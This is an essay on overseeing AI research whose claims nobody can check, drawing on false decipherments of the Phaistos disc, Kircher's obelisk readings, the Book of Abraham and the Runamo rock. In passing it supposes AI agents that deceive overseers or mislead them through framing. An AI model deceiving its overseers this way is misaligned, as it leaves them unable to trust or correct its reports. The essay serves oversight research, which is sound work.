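# False translations and the oversight of AI claims nobody can yet check

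## Why an unread script resembles an AI answer nobody can check

The Phaistos disc is a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete, stamped with a script nobody can read. The Italian archaeologist Luigi Pernier found it in 1908 in an outbuilding of the Minoan palace at Phaistos. Its two sides carry 241 signs, which lines divide into 61 groups. There are 45 different signs, each a small picture, such as a running man, a shield or a cat. *How Not to Decipher the Phaistos Disc* (Duhoux, 2000), a critical review of attempts to read the disc, dates the layer in which it lay to about 1850 to 1600 BC.

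In 1911 the *Burlington Magazine* printed *An Interpretation of the Phaistos Disk*, a translation by F. Melian Stawell of Newnham College, Cambridge. Stawell took each picture to stand for the opening sound of its Greek name, so the shield, *aspis*, gave "as" and the axe, *pelekus*, gave "pe". This method produced a hymn to Athena in the dochmiac metre, which Greek tradition assigned to ecstatic rites. The hymn opens with "Lady, all hail, deliver!" and is a plea for the goddess to come and accept the spoils of war. Stawell thought the disc had its shape because it was a mould for a pair of cymbals with the words of the chant on them.

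Suppose a historian of Greek religion read the article that year while writing a book on Athena. If Stawell was right, people in Crete were already praying to Athena in Greek around 1600 BC, and the book would have to say so. The historian could judge whether the Greek was plausible and whether the English followed from it, but no one could tell whether the signs on the disc stood for that Greek.

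Other opinions were available, but they conflicted. Harper's Magazine (1911) had carried the first published attempt in January. It was by George Hempl, listed on the contents page as professor of Germanic philology at Stanford. Hempl used the same principle and got a different text, in which a prophetess named Xipho dedicates spoils and a sacrifice follows amid calls for silence. Stawell found his Greek unnatural and the sense unsatisfactory. Ten years later Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, who could not read the disc himself, dismissed both readings in *The Palace of Minos* and added that the language might still be Greek.

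People who rely on advanced AI systems can end up where that historian was. A company might set AI agents to investigate whether its next model is safe to release. The agents return a clear, well-argued report, but the staff who must act on it lack the ability to redo the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, because the work is hard to supervise, and that this holds for human researchers as well. Several reports that agree may help less than one would hope, because the agents share weights, training and data and so are apt to make the same mistakes. Similarly, Hempl and Stawell both found Athena's name on the disc, but Stawell had started from Hempl's work.

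An overseer can evaluate an output or the process that produced it. Carlsmith applies this distinction to AI research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Most real evaluation combines the two. The historian would have considered both how well the hymn reads and the fact that Hempl held a chair at Stanford, though not in Greek. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far AI assistance can extend people's ability to judge outputs. His hard case is the average worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, trying to evaluate new research in string theory.

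### Oversight, answer keys and decipherment

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisors cannot judge the answers unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two earlier definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues meant the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The concern had shifted from limited human time to limited human ability, and both concerns persist. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) emphasizes verifying outputs efficiently, while *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires oversight to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning.

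The overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to accept an AI output. In the example above, the overseer is the company's staff, though it could also be a weaker AI model. For a translation, it is the historian.

An answer key is a set of known correct answers used to score outputs. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the 2022 definition, depended on one. Participants answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, which participants took under a time limit. Participants using the chatbot scored substantially higher than the chatbot alone and than they did unaided. The researchers could measure this only because both tests come with correct answers. For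 a translation, the answer key is a reference translation that specialists trust, and the disc has none.

Decipherment is working out how to read an unknown script or language. It is easier when only one of the two is unknown. In 1952, Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Mycenaean Greece and Crete, which turned out to record Greek. Both the script and the language of the disc are unknown.

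The best help a decipherer can have is a bilingual, an inscription that gives the same text in a known and an unknown language or script. Robert Hamilton Lang found one at Idalion in Cyprus in 1869, with the same text in Phoenician, which scholars could read, and in Greek written in the then undeciphered Cypriot syllabary. It enabled them to decipher the syllabary.

A held-out text is one that was not used to build a reading, so it can test that reading. If a second disc were found and Stawell's sound-values gave sensible Greek without new rules, her hymn would deserve reconsideration. But Stawell knew of no other example of the script. Ninety years later Duhoux still thought the script unique, apart from a general resemblance to the signs on an axe from the Arkalokhori cave in Crete.

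She did look for something close to a held-out test. By her own account, she settled her sound values before she knew the details of the Cypriot syllabary, then compared the two. Of the 27 sounds that both scripts represent, she saw a marked likeness between the signs for 21, a possible one for two and none for four. The idea was good, but she judged the likenesses herself, knowing which verdict would help her, and gave no standard for what counted as a likeness.

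### Uncheckable and unchecked claims

A claim is uncheckable when no one available has the evidence or the method to test it at the time, and unchecked when someone could test it now but no one has. A reader who sees either kind in print may not be able to tell which it is.

The disc provides examples of both. One unchecked claim was the accuracy of a drawing of it that Evans published in 1909. The drawing shows five dots at the start of one side and four at the start of the other, but the disc has five on each, and Evans's own text mentions five. Anyone with a good photograph could have caught the error. Duhoux writes that a surprising number of would-be decipherers still relied on the drawing, and it misled even Alice Kober, whose analysis helped prepare the way for Ventris. Jean Faucounau, who claimed to read the disc as an early form of Greek, reprinted it in 1999.

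No amount of money or effort would have let the historian check the hymn in 1911, and the outlook has hardly improved. Swansea University's *The Phaistos disc (disk)* quotes the judgement in Daniels and Bright's survey of writing systems that "nothing suggests that a verifiable decipherment will ever be achieved".

A single document can contain both checkable and uncheckable claims. Stawell argued that the text runs from the rim inwards, partly because the signs near the centre of one side are cramped, as if the writer were running out of room. Anyone could check this by examining the disc, and Duhoux confirms that the maker stamped it from the outside in. This did not support her translation, since Hempl had also read the text inwards.

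A claim that nobody can check may also become partly checkable later. In 1911 nobody could compare the disc with Greek of roughly its age, because nobody could read any. Linear B, deciphered in 1952, has since provided some. Duhoux counted the elements that seem to stand before and after word stems on the disc and found 15 "prefixes" to 8 "suffixes". Greek texts of the same length in Linear B have one or two prefixes to between four and nine suffixes. A text in Linear A, an earlier Cretan script whose language remains unknown, has 17 prefixes to 12 suffixes. On this measure the disc looks more like Linear A than like Greek. Duhoux concludes only that a Greek decipherment "stands an excellent chance of being suspect". This falls well short of a refutation, but readers of the *Burlington Magazine* in 1911 could not have reached even that conclusion.

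An overseer may be able to check an answer they could never have produced. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people could follow every line, but they do not need to, because the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Theorists have studied how a powerful but untrusted "prover" can convince a weak "verifier" that a hard computation came out right. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* warns that the classical results do not apply directly when the computation includes something whose workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgment. Deciding whether a line of Greek sounds natural requires that kind of judgment.

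By these definitions, the string theory in Carlsmith's example is unchecked as long as some physicist could assess it, and becomes uncheckable only when no physicist can.

Unchecked claims pile up because checking a claim usually takes more work than making one. Duhoux complains of the time and printed space it takes to refute a bad decipherment. John Chadwick, who worked with Ventris on Linear B, asked people not to send him their solutions to the disc. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who studies the Indus script of South Asia, gets emails every week from enthusiasts who say they have solved it, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The script's inscriptions run to only about five signs each, and no bilingual text exists to test a solution against. AI systems can produce claims far faster than any enthusiast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature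 on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Why translation is a useful case

A false translation can be as fluent as a true one, and we can see this from the disc even though nobody knows what its text means. People have read it as Basque, Chinese, Greek, Luwian, Slavic, Sumerian and more. Duhoux points out that if one of these decipherments is correct, all the others are wrong. They include Stawell's hymn, Hempl's dedication, and a land document addressed to someone called Nestor, written in Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia. At least two of these three translations must be false, though all three are connected and meaningful.

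Stawell's rules may explain the fluency. She let certain vowels interchange, let an *n* drop out before a consonant, and let an *a* follow any syllable without a sign to mark it. She had precedents for these rules, although the one for the unwritten *a* came from Sanskrit. Each rule gave her more Greek words to choose from, and she considered sense when choosing, so some of the hymn's sense is her own. A language model's prose likewise stays fluent when its content is wrong. Even accurate content can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it.

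Another advantage of translation is that the correct reading sometimes becomes known later. Someone digs up a bilingual inscription, or scholars learn to read the script by some other route, and anyone can then check the old translations against a reading the translators didn't have. AI researchers have noticed the resemblance too. Paul Christiano, for example, has posed the oversight problem using a model that learns Klingon when no bilingual speaker exists to check it.

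Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the goal of scalable oversight as working out how to get models to output the truth even when no human knows it or can verify it. He suggests looking at how science has managed this, since people have used it to converge on truths they did not previously know. One way to tell good ideas from bad is whether they solve practical problems or predict the results of experiments. Hubinger has less faith in peer review, which he compares to training a model against a grader. He thinks this sort of pressure explains why whole disciplines have drifted into publishing striking results that do not replicate. He gives most of the credit to people who work on a problem in good faith for a long time and share what they find. He also favours markets, which let people bet on an idea before the result is known.

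Nothing practical goes wrong if the disc is not a hymn, so outcomes seldom correct the translator, and peers who cannot read the script have little evidence to judge the translation by. Translators do often act in good faith. Stawell marked her weak points, called one of her readings "particularly doubtful", and told readers that the friends who had helped her were not committed to her conclusions. People overseeing AI cannot assume the same good faith. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* observes that oversight matters most when people do not know whether they can trust any model. Sincere translators can show how honest errors survive, but they are a weaker guide to a system that sets out to deceive.

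The evidence below starts with case histories of translations, followed by blind tests and newly found texts, theory, controlled experiments with AI systems, and observations of AI outputs in use. We can learn something different from each about how people detect errors, how long detection takes, and the harm of trusting too early.

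## Egyptian translations that waited for someone able to read the script

Nobody can read the Phaistos disc, so there is nothing to compare Stawell's hymn with. Egyptian hieroglyphs make a better test. Knowledge of the script died out in late antiquity and scholars recovered it only in the nineteenth century, so anyone can now check earlier translations, such as those by Athanasius Kircher and Joseph Smith. Kircher, a Jesuit, published readings of obelisks in Rome between 1650 and 1655. Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint movement, published the Book of Abraham in Illinois in 1842, when a few people in Europe had begun to read Egyptian but hardly anyone in America had.

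### Kircher and the obelisks

Kircher was one of the most respected scholars of his day. He taught at the Collegium Romanum, the Jesuit college in Rome, and his museum was a compulsory stop for visitors to the city, according to *Athanasius Kircher et le déchiffrement des hiéroglyphes* by the Liège Egyptologist Winand (2022). He also had relevant knowledge, having published the first work on Coptic grammar in a European language in 1636. Coptic is the last form of Egyptian, written mostly in Greek letters, and Egyptian Christians still use it in their liturgy.

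In about 1647 Pope Innocent X decided to put up a broken obelisk in the Piazza Navona, outside his family's palace. He gave Kircher the job of securing the pieces and explaining the inscriptions. Kircher published his translation in 1650 as *Obeliscus Pamphilius*. A much larger work, *Oedipus Aegyptiacus*, followed between 1652 and 1655 and covered almost every hieroglyphic inscription then known in Europe.

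Kircher even seemed to pass a test. He predicted the signs on missing fragments of the obelisk, and when the fragments were found, he reported that he had been right. His contemporaries thought this close to miraculous, and he saw the grace of God in it. Beinlich, in *Athanasius Kircher und die Kenntnis vom Alten Ägypten*, attributes it to Kircher's skill at recognising patterns. The obelisk repeats sequences of signs on its different faces, so a careful observer could fill many of the gaps. Kircher also made mistakes in his reconstruction, which nobody at the time could see. The missing fragments were a kind of held-out text, but predicting their signs did not require understanding them, and someone who thought the signs were pure decoration could have done as well.

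Kircher thought that each sign was a symbol of something sacred and that the script did not record speech. He took this view from Renaissance scholars, who had it from late-antique authors, above all from a treatise on hieroglyphs attributed to Horapollo and rediscovered in 1419. According to Beinlich's reconstruction, Kircher translated by replacing every sign with its symbolic value, which gave him a string of nouns, and then supplying verbs to join them. A snake meant life and a wavy line meant water, so the two together could mean "the water of life" or "the life of water", whichever suited the signs around them.

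Kircher's translations could be far from the original. Greek speakers called the Roman emperor *autokrator*, and the signs on the obelisk spell out this title sound by sound. Kircher read the same signs as a sentence about Osiris, the creator of fertility, and a being called Mophta, who draws Osiris's generative power down from heaven into his own realm. Beinlich notes that anyone who understands the system can produce more such translations, and shows how the Egyptian word for "great" would have become "Osiris of heaven". Kircher's method was consistent enough that another person could have applied it and agreed with him.

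Winand compares a longer passage with the modern reading. In Kircher's version, a lunar spirit opens the door of the world and brings abundance through an inflow of sacred moisture. A solar spirit draws down the upper waters with the help of a mystical image, a protective tablet and a statue of Mophta. Worshippers are then told to perform a rite in which they make one statue shaped like an ankh, the Egyptian looped cross, and another shaped like an altar. The door of the world will then open under the rule of the sun and moon.

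The signs in fact praise the Roman emperor Domitian, in whose reign masons carved them. According to the inscriptions, he has filled the earth with food, his activity floods everything that exists and everything that does not, and he is brilliant in counsel. "His name is higher than the vault of heaven", and his glory reaches the rays of the sun.

Kircher's reading of one sign shows how he got from the obelisk to the rite. The sign depicts the sky goddess Nut, but Kircher saw a person stretched out over an altar with the letters O and C inside it. Coptic scribes shortened their word for "Lord" to two letters. Kircher had misread one of them as an O, so he took the O and C for the Lord's name. He also took them for the sun and the moon, which they resemble. Directly above, he identified a second Coptic name of God, although nothing on the stone stood for the first of its two letters. Two divine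 names, one above the other, hardly looked like a coincidence, and Kircher translated the group as a prayer.

The coincidence came from Kircher's freedom to vary his interpretation until the text made sense. He could choose what a picture showed, whether to treat it as a picture or a letter, and which of its associations mattered, and he had no grammar to rule anything out. He also expected to find Christian truths in Egypt, because he believed its sages had preserved wisdom going back to Adam. With so many choices and such a clear expectation, he was almost certain to find the Trinity somewhere, and he found it in a winged sun with snakes at the top of the obelisk.

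### The evidence that Kircher rejected

In 1650 nobody could read hieroglyphs, but Kircher had an ancient translation of some. The fourth-century Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus had preserved Hermapion's Greek version of part of the text on an obelisk that now stands in the Piazza del Popolo in Rome. The translation consists of royal titles and praise of King Ramesses. Together with the obelisk, it nearly formed a bilingual text, and Winand thinks that despite its inaccuracies it was a solid enough starting point for a decipherment. Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc, the French scholar who had started Kircher on his Coptic studies, urged him to take it seriously.

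Kircher examined Hermapion's translation and rejected it. He argued that obelisks carried sacred doctrine and so could not record the deeds of kings, which meant that a translation full of kings must be wrong. He asked what Ramesses could have to do with the oxen, arms and eagles on the stone. He allowed only that the text might belong to another monument. He was using his theory to decide which evidence could count against it. Most other scholars of the period ignored the passage, many because they thought it was a crude forgery. If Winand is right about its value, scholars in 1650 could have checked the claim that hieroglyphs were purely symbolic but had not, even though they had no way to check most of the translations based on it.

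Some of Kircher's evidence was hard for others to examine. On delicate points of doctrine he liked to quote Abenephius, an author who wrote in Arabic, but he was secretive about the manuscript. In one passage Abenephius confirms Kircher's account of the Trinity in words that nearly repeat Kircher's own. Winand suggests that studying the Arabic quotations might show whether the source was genuine.

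Kircher had doubters from early on. Peiresc, who died in 1637, was already unhappy with Kircher's haste and secrecy. Descartes, who died in the year *Obeliscus Pamphilius* appeared, had made it clear that he wanted nothing more to do with him. The poet Quirinus Kuhlmann said Kircher's work was only words.

But few of the doubters had a better idea of how the script worked. Stolzenberg (2013), in *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx*, points out that most scholars doubted that Kircher had found the key to the hieroglyphs but agreed with him that they were symbols encoding sacred mysteries. This symbolic theory remained dominant until at least the early eighteenth century. It is an example of correlated errors, where several judges make the same mistake. A poll of scholars in 1660 would have found plenty of criticism of Kircher's translations but very little of the assumption behind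 them.

Scholars took his system apart soon after his death in 1680, more than a century before anyone could replace his translations with correct ones.

### What the Rosetta Stone settled

In 1799, during Napoleon's campaign in Egypt, the French found a stone at Rosetta with a decree that Egyptian priests had issued in 196 BC. The decree is written in Greek and in Egyptian, with the Egyptian in both hieroglyphs and the everyday script called demotic. The British took the stone in 1801 and shipped it to the British Museum, but Polis describes how copies and casts were by then spreading among European scholars. The scholars now had a real bilingual text, but deciphering the Egyptian still took more than twenty years.

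Jean-François Champollion finished his famous *Letter to M. Dacier* on 22 September 1822, according to Fournet (2022), and presented his results to the Academy of Inscriptions in Paris five days later. *Letter to M. Dacier* was narrower than its reputation suggests. As its full title announces, it dealt with the phonetic signs that Egyptians used for the names and titles of Greek and Roman rulers, which were not enough to read an Egyptian text. In 1824 he went further and described the script as "figurative, symbolic and phonetic" at once, sometimes almost within a single word (quoted in Académie des Inscriptions et Belles-Lettres, 2022). Kircher had been right that some signs stand for ideas but had missed that many others stand for sounds. Scholars could later test the new readings on a second bilingual text, the Canopus Decree.

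By 1827 Champollion had found the names of Domitian, his father Vespasian and his brother Titus on the obelisk in the Piazza Navona. Other obelisks had equally worldly inscriptions. One in the garden of the Villa Celimontana in Rome bears the names and titles of Ramesses II, which Kircher had translated as a text about Osiris flowing down through several worlds and a sacred tablet to be worn for protection.

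In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in 1831, Champollion accused Kircher of publishing translations he did not believe in and of citing authors who had never existed to support them. Beinlich defends Kircher's logic and complains that most of his critics never tried to understand how he worked. The secrecy about Abenephius leaves room for suspicion, but fraud isn't needed to explain the translations, since someone who applied Kircher's rules faithfully would have got much the same results.

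Kircher also helped Champollion, who prepared for the decipherment by learning Coptic, partly from Kircher's books. Kircher had argued that Coptic was the language of the ancient Egyptians. Beinlich considers this decisive, since a script is no use to someone who doesn't know the language it records. Scholars correctly read their first hieroglyph, the sign for *f*, by comparing it with a Coptic letter. Winand gives Kircher less credit, noting that he took over much of the preparatory work from Tommaso Obicini, who had died before finishing it, and that he confused letters and neglected grammar. Champollion found Kircher's engravings of inscriptions full of mistakes, but Adolf Erman, who translated the Navona obelisk in 1917, found details in them that later editions had lost.

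Kircher's translations of the obelisks were badly wrong, but his work also included a useful introduction to Coptic, so it would have been a mistake to trust or reject all of it. His Coptic was more reliable because it came from grammars and word lists that Arabic-speaking Copts had compiled, and other scholars could check it against the manuscripts. One of those scholars, Guillaume Bonjour, was correcting it by the end of the century.

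### The Book of Abraham

In the summer of 1835, a travelling exhibitor, Michael Chandler, brought four mummies and some papyri to Kirtland, Ohio, where Joseph Smith was based. Smith soon announced that the rolls contained teachings of the patriarch Abraham. He wanted only the papyri, but Chandler would not sell them separately, so Smith and several others bought the whole collection for $2,400. That was roughly the market price, according to the Joseph Smith Papers' introduction to the documents, *Book of Abraham and Related Manuscripts*.

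Chandler also signed a certificate that a sample decipherment Smith had given him agreed "in the most minute matters" with what he had learned from experts in many cities. Chandler had mummies to sell, and he could not have known whether the decipherment was correct. Champollion's findings had reached only a small group of American scholars, and probably nobody in the country could have judged the sample.

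People formed opinions quickly anyway. One Church member wrote to his parents that many learned people had examined the characters and could say very little about them, yet Joseph could read them. The experts' failure counted in Smith's favour. A Cleveland newspaper ran the story under the title "Another Humbug". Neither the letter-writer nor the editor could check Smith's account against the papyri.

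Smith said that he had translated his first scripture, the Book of Mormon, "by the gift and power of God", and did not present himself as a linguist. He had also made what he called a new translation of the Bible from the King James Version, apparently without an ancient manuscript. He and his clerks nevertheless studied the papyri, copying out characters and compiling a grammar that gave each character five degrees of meaning, each more elaborate than the one before. Jensen notes in *Joseph Smith and the Book of Abraham* that some earlier scholars had also supposed that a single Egyptian character could hold a lot of information. Kircher interpreted hieroglyphs this way, although historians have yet to explain how such ideas may have reached Smith. Egyptologists, including Latter-day Saints, find nothing in the grammar that helps with reading Egyptian.

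Smith dictated part of the Book of Abraham in 1835 and the rest in early 1842, and the Church's newspaper, the *Times and Seasons*, printed it in March 1842. It is about 3,500 words long and tells of Abraham's escape from being sacrificed, his journey towards Egypt, and what God taught him about the stars and the creation. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026) quotes its heading, which calls it a translation of ancient records and the writings of Abraham, "written by his own hand, upon papyrus". The newspaper also printed three facsimiles, which are pictures from the papyri, with explanations of their figures. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints canonised the book in 1880 and still regards it as scripture.

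Egyptologists could check the explanations of the facsimiles long before they could check the text. The French Egyptologist Théodule Devéria disputed them in 1861, according to Utah Lighthouse Ministry's *Book of Abraham*, a page by critics of the Church. In 1912 Franklin Spalding, the Episcopal bishop of Utah, published unfavourable opinions from eight more scholars. But the papyri themselves were unavailable, because Smith's family had sold them in 1856 and most had probably burned in the Chicago fire of 1871.

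In 1966 Aziz Atiya, a historian at the University of Utah, came across surviving fragments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The museum gave them to the Church in 1967, and the Church published them in its magazine. One fragment has the picture that Smith printed as Facsimile 1, and readers could now see the writing around it.

### What the fragments settled and what they left open

Egyptologists agree that the fragments come from texts that Egyptians buried with the dead: a Book of Breathing for a man named Horos, and copies of the Book of the Dead for two other people. The Joseph Smith Papers' *Fragment of Book of Breathing for Horos–A* dates its papyrus to between 238 and about 153 BC. The date alone doesn't show when the text was composed, since a papyrus of 200 BC could hold a copy of a much older work. But none of the fragments names Abraham or mentions any event in the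 Book of Abraham. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints acknowledges this in *Translation and Historicity of the Book of Abraham* (2016), an essay it first posted in 2014, which states that Egyptologists inside and outside the Church agree that the characters "do not match the translation given in the book of Abraham". Scholars agree less about the pictures.

The dispute is about whether the fragments are what Smith translated. The Church offers two explanations, and they are quite different.

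The first explanation is that the source is missing. Witnesses described a long roll or several rolls, and only a fraction survives. The text beside Facsimile 1 might not have been the source, because Egyptian scribes sometimes placed a picture away from the passage it illustrated. The Church concludes that what is left is probably not enough to assess Smith's ability to translate papyri.

Robert Ritner, an Egyptologist at the University of Chicago who edited the papyri, did not accept this. In an interview quoted in the online discussion *Robert K. Ritner's The Joseph Smith Egyptian Papyri* (Tacenda, 2012), he said that the only parallels between the book and the papyri are in the facsimiles. Those parallels matter because the book's first chapter refers readers to a picture "at the commencement of this record", and that picture stood at the beginning of the surviving Book of Breathing.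 Smith's explanations of the facsimiles can also be checked without any lost roll. Smith explained the characters above one figure's head in the third facsimile as the name of King Pharaoh, but Ritner read them as the name of the goddess Isis.

The 1835 manuscripts of the book provide further evidence. They have Egyptian characters in the left margin, most of them copied from the papyri, which suggests that Smith's clerks connected the English text with those characters, though no record explains how. On the whole, Ritner's argument is stronger. A lost roll could still be the source, but the book's manuscripts and pictures both point to papyri that Smith is known to have had, and a lost roll would not make the explanation of the third facsimile correct.

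The second explanation is that Smith studied the papyri and received a revelation about Abraham that did not have to match the characters on them. In its essay, the Church says this view assumes "a broader definition of the words translator and translation". The sociologist Armand Mauss, in Washington State University's *Mormons discuss Book of Abraham translation*, called the essay "an official recognition — even a concession" that Smith did not translate scripture in the scholarly sense.

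People around Smith were already speaking of revelation, so it would be unfair to treat the second explanation as an excuse thought up after 1967. FAIR's *Production of the Book of Abraham*, a defence of the book by a Latter-day Saint organisation, cites, among others, Warren Parrish, a scribe who said he had written down "the translation of the Egyptian Hieroglyphicks" as Smith claimed to receive it by inspiration from heaven. But Parrish's wording contains two claims, that the words came from heaven and that they translated the hieroglyphs, and the second explanation keeps only the first.

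Not all believing scholars want to give up the claim that Smith translated an ancient text. Sederholm (2014), a Latter-day Saint who studies Egyptology, cites a June 1844 sermon in which Smith said he had learned a teaching from the third chapter by translating papyrus "now in my house". Sederholm sees no "wiggle room" in this statement. The historian Terryl Givens is more willing to suppose that Smith was doing something other than translating an ancient text. *We May Not Understand Our Words* (2020), a review in a Latter-day Saint journal, examines Givens's argument at length.

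The Church prefers to judge the book by how well it fits the ancient world. For instance, the book mentions a "plain of Olishem", a name not found in the Bible. An inscription that scholars did not translate until the twentieth century mentions a town called Ulisum in north-western Syria. A match with something Smith could not have read is the right kind of evidence, but its weight is hard to judge because nobody listed beforehand which details should match, how close a match had to be, or how many mismatches would count against the book. The Church does not claim that such parallels prove the book true, and it bases the book's standing as scripture on faith.

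The two sides have not agreed on how to settle the matter. In 2020, half a century after the fragments were published, a Latter-day Saint scholar replied to Ritner in a statement published by The Interpreter Foundation. He wrote that every scholar starts from existing beliefs and that Ritner's ruled out divine involvement. He had suggested that he and Ritner produce an academic volume together, and had proposed guidelines for it.

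### Deciding beforehand what would count as an error

Kircher's translations were fanciful, but he printed a copy of each inscription with the signs numbered and put the same numbers in his Latin, so readers could match his words to the signs. Nobody could use these numbers to correct him in 1650. Once Egyptologists could read the script, they could look at sign 24, recognize the goddess Nut, and know exactly which of his words were wrong.

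He never said what would show that he was mistaken, so he could decide what counted as the evidence came in. He took the missing fragments as support when they matched his prediction, but when Hermapion's translation contradicted him, he said it belonged to another monument.

It was also unclear what "translation" meant for the Book of Abraham. Smith never explained in detail how he had produced the text, and while nobody could compare it with the papyri, his readers had no need to ask whether he meant a rendering of the characters or a revelation that came while he was studying them. Readers had to ask once the fragments made a comparison possible. The fragments are strong evidence that the text does not render the characters, but they are not evidence against a revelation. The lost-roll explanation can still be tested, since someone might find a papyrus with Abraham's story on it. But if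 the text never had to match the characters, no papyrus can be evidence for or against the book.

This may be acceptable to a believer, because faith in the book never depended on Egyptologists. It would not be acceptable for the company in the earlier example, whose AI agents have reported that its next model is safe to release. If the staff accept the report without settling what "safe" means, the agents or the staff can say after an accident that it only meant safe under normal use. The staff could ask at the start which events would show the report to be wrong, and have the agents link each conclusion to the result it rests on, as Kircher linked his Latin to numbered signs. This would not tell them whether the report is true, but it would make a mistake much easier to recognise once someone can check.

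## False translations that someone could have checked at the time

Kircher's readers had no good way to test most of his translations until the French found the Rosetta Stone. Other false translations have lasted for years even though someone could have tested them the week they appeared, by visiting a rock, spending fifteen minutes with pencil and paper, or asking a native speaker.

### Runamo

Runamo is a band of dark, cracked rock about 80 feet long in Blekinge, in southern Sweden. Around 1200 the Danish historian Saxo Grammaticus wrote that the cracks were letters and that a legendary king, Harald Wartooth, had ordered craftsmen to carve them in memory of his father's deeds. King Valdemar of Denmark had sent men to read the letters, but they could not. Saxo blamed mud and the feet of travellers on the road that crosses the rock. Bennike, reviewing Rud Kjems's book *Runamo*, points out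 that people still used runes in Valdemar's time, so the party must have included someone who could read them. Their failure was early evidence that the cracks were not writing.

In the seventeenth century the Danish antiquary Ole Worm sent a friend to read the Runamo marks, and the friend could make out one word. The Swedish antiquary Brocman inspected the marks in 1762 and concluded that they were natural. The antiquary Arendt came to the same conclusion early in the nineteenth century, according to Burman Becker in *Herinnering aan het Runamo-opschrift* (1868).

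In 1832 the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters set up a commission to solve the puzzle. Its expert on runes was Finnur Magnússon, an Icelander in Copenhagen who also misread the runes on the Ruthwell Cross in Scotland. The other members were a historian, an artist named Christensen, and Johan Georg Forchhammer, Denmark's leading geologist. Forchhammer had to decide which marks were natural and which were man-made, and the rest of the commission's work depended on his answer.

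The commission went to Blekinge in the summer of 1833. While workers cleaned the rock at Runamo, the members visited a similar dike at Maklamo, which also had figures and scratches on it. They judged those to be natural. They then returned to Runamo and decided that some of the marks there were carvings, even though they had just seen that this kind of rock can be marked naturally. Saxo had written about Runamo but not about Maklamo.

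Forchhammer chalked the lines on the rock that he thought someone had carved. Christensen drew the chalked lines first, then added the other cracks in very fine strokes. The bold signs in the finished drawing stood out because Forchhammer had chalked them. Magnússon recognised some of the signs as runes and took the others for runes he did not know. In December the commission reported that Runamo had an inscription.

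Magnússon still could not read the inscription after ten months. On 22 May 1834, he tried starting at the end and reading from right to left, and arrived at a text. It helped that he took most of the signs to be bind runes, in which a carver merges two or more letters into one, because he could then decide which letters each sign contained. He read the inscription as a verse prayer to the gods for Harald's victory in battle. The English version that Beachcombing (2011) prints on a history blog includes the plea to Odin and Freyr to "Destroy, destroy / Our enemies!" Saxo, the historian who had given everyone a reason to look for an inscription, had said that it was about the deeds of Harald's father, so Magnússon's reading contradicted him.

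Magnússon announced his discovery that year and in 1841 published a 743-page book on it, 341 pages of which dealt with the reading of the Runamo runes. Scholars in Germany, Russia and the Netherlands spread the news with admiration.

Several Swedes had disputed the claim before the book came out, arguing that all the cracks were natural. One of them, the chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, had examined the rock in 1836. Their objections did not stop the book's publication or spoil its reception.

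Jens Jacob Asmussen Worsaae, a Danish archaeologist in his early twenties, visited Runamo in 1842 and saw at once that the marks were natural. He got a meeting with King Christian VIII, who paid for a new investigation. In 1844 he went back with a painter, who drew the whole dike and took plaster casts of the part with the supposed inscription. Worsaae published his findings the same year. Nearly everyone, including the king, soon agreed with him.

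Worsaae succeeded where the Swedes had failed, perhaps because he had the king's support, but the casts must also have helped. People in Copenhagen had known the rock mainly from a drawing that already reflected Forchhammer's opinion, and the casts let them see its surface without the chalk.

### Errors inherited from an earlier step

Good work at the later steps could not correct the mistake Forchhammer made when he chalked the lines. Christensen copied the lines faithfully. Magnússon knew a great deal about runes but relied on Forchhammer, a geologist, to tell him which lines were carved. Reviewers abroad could judge Magnússon's Old Norse and his use of the sagas, but the error was in neither. Each of them accepted the error from the step before and added work that made the inscription look better established.

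The poem should hardly have changed anyone's mind about the chalk, though it seemed to show that Forchhammer had been right, because people don't expect to find a poem in natural cracks. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely Magnússon was to find a text if the marks were runes than if they were cracks. He could choose the direction of reading, split a sign into several letters and allow for unknown runes, and he was willing to go on for ten months. With that much freedom he was likely to find a text either way, so the two probabilities were nearly equal.

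The easiest check was probably to chisel into the marks. According to Beachcombing, geologists later did this and found that the marks were too deep for a carver to have made. Forchhammer could have tried it on one chalked line in the summer of 1833. If the commission did not want to damage an ancient monument, it could have washed off the chalk and asked a second geologist to mark the carved lines without seeing the first set. Very different results would have shown that the method didn't work, though similar results would have proved less, because a second geologist who had also read Saxo might have made the same mistakes.

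Worsaae held Forchhammer chiefly responsible. Forchhammer replied that it was not his fault if Magnússon had taken the figures for runes, although he himself had once written in a letter that he was convinced they were runes. Forchhammer's career went on as before. Magnússon, who had trusted him, took the affair very hard and died three years later.

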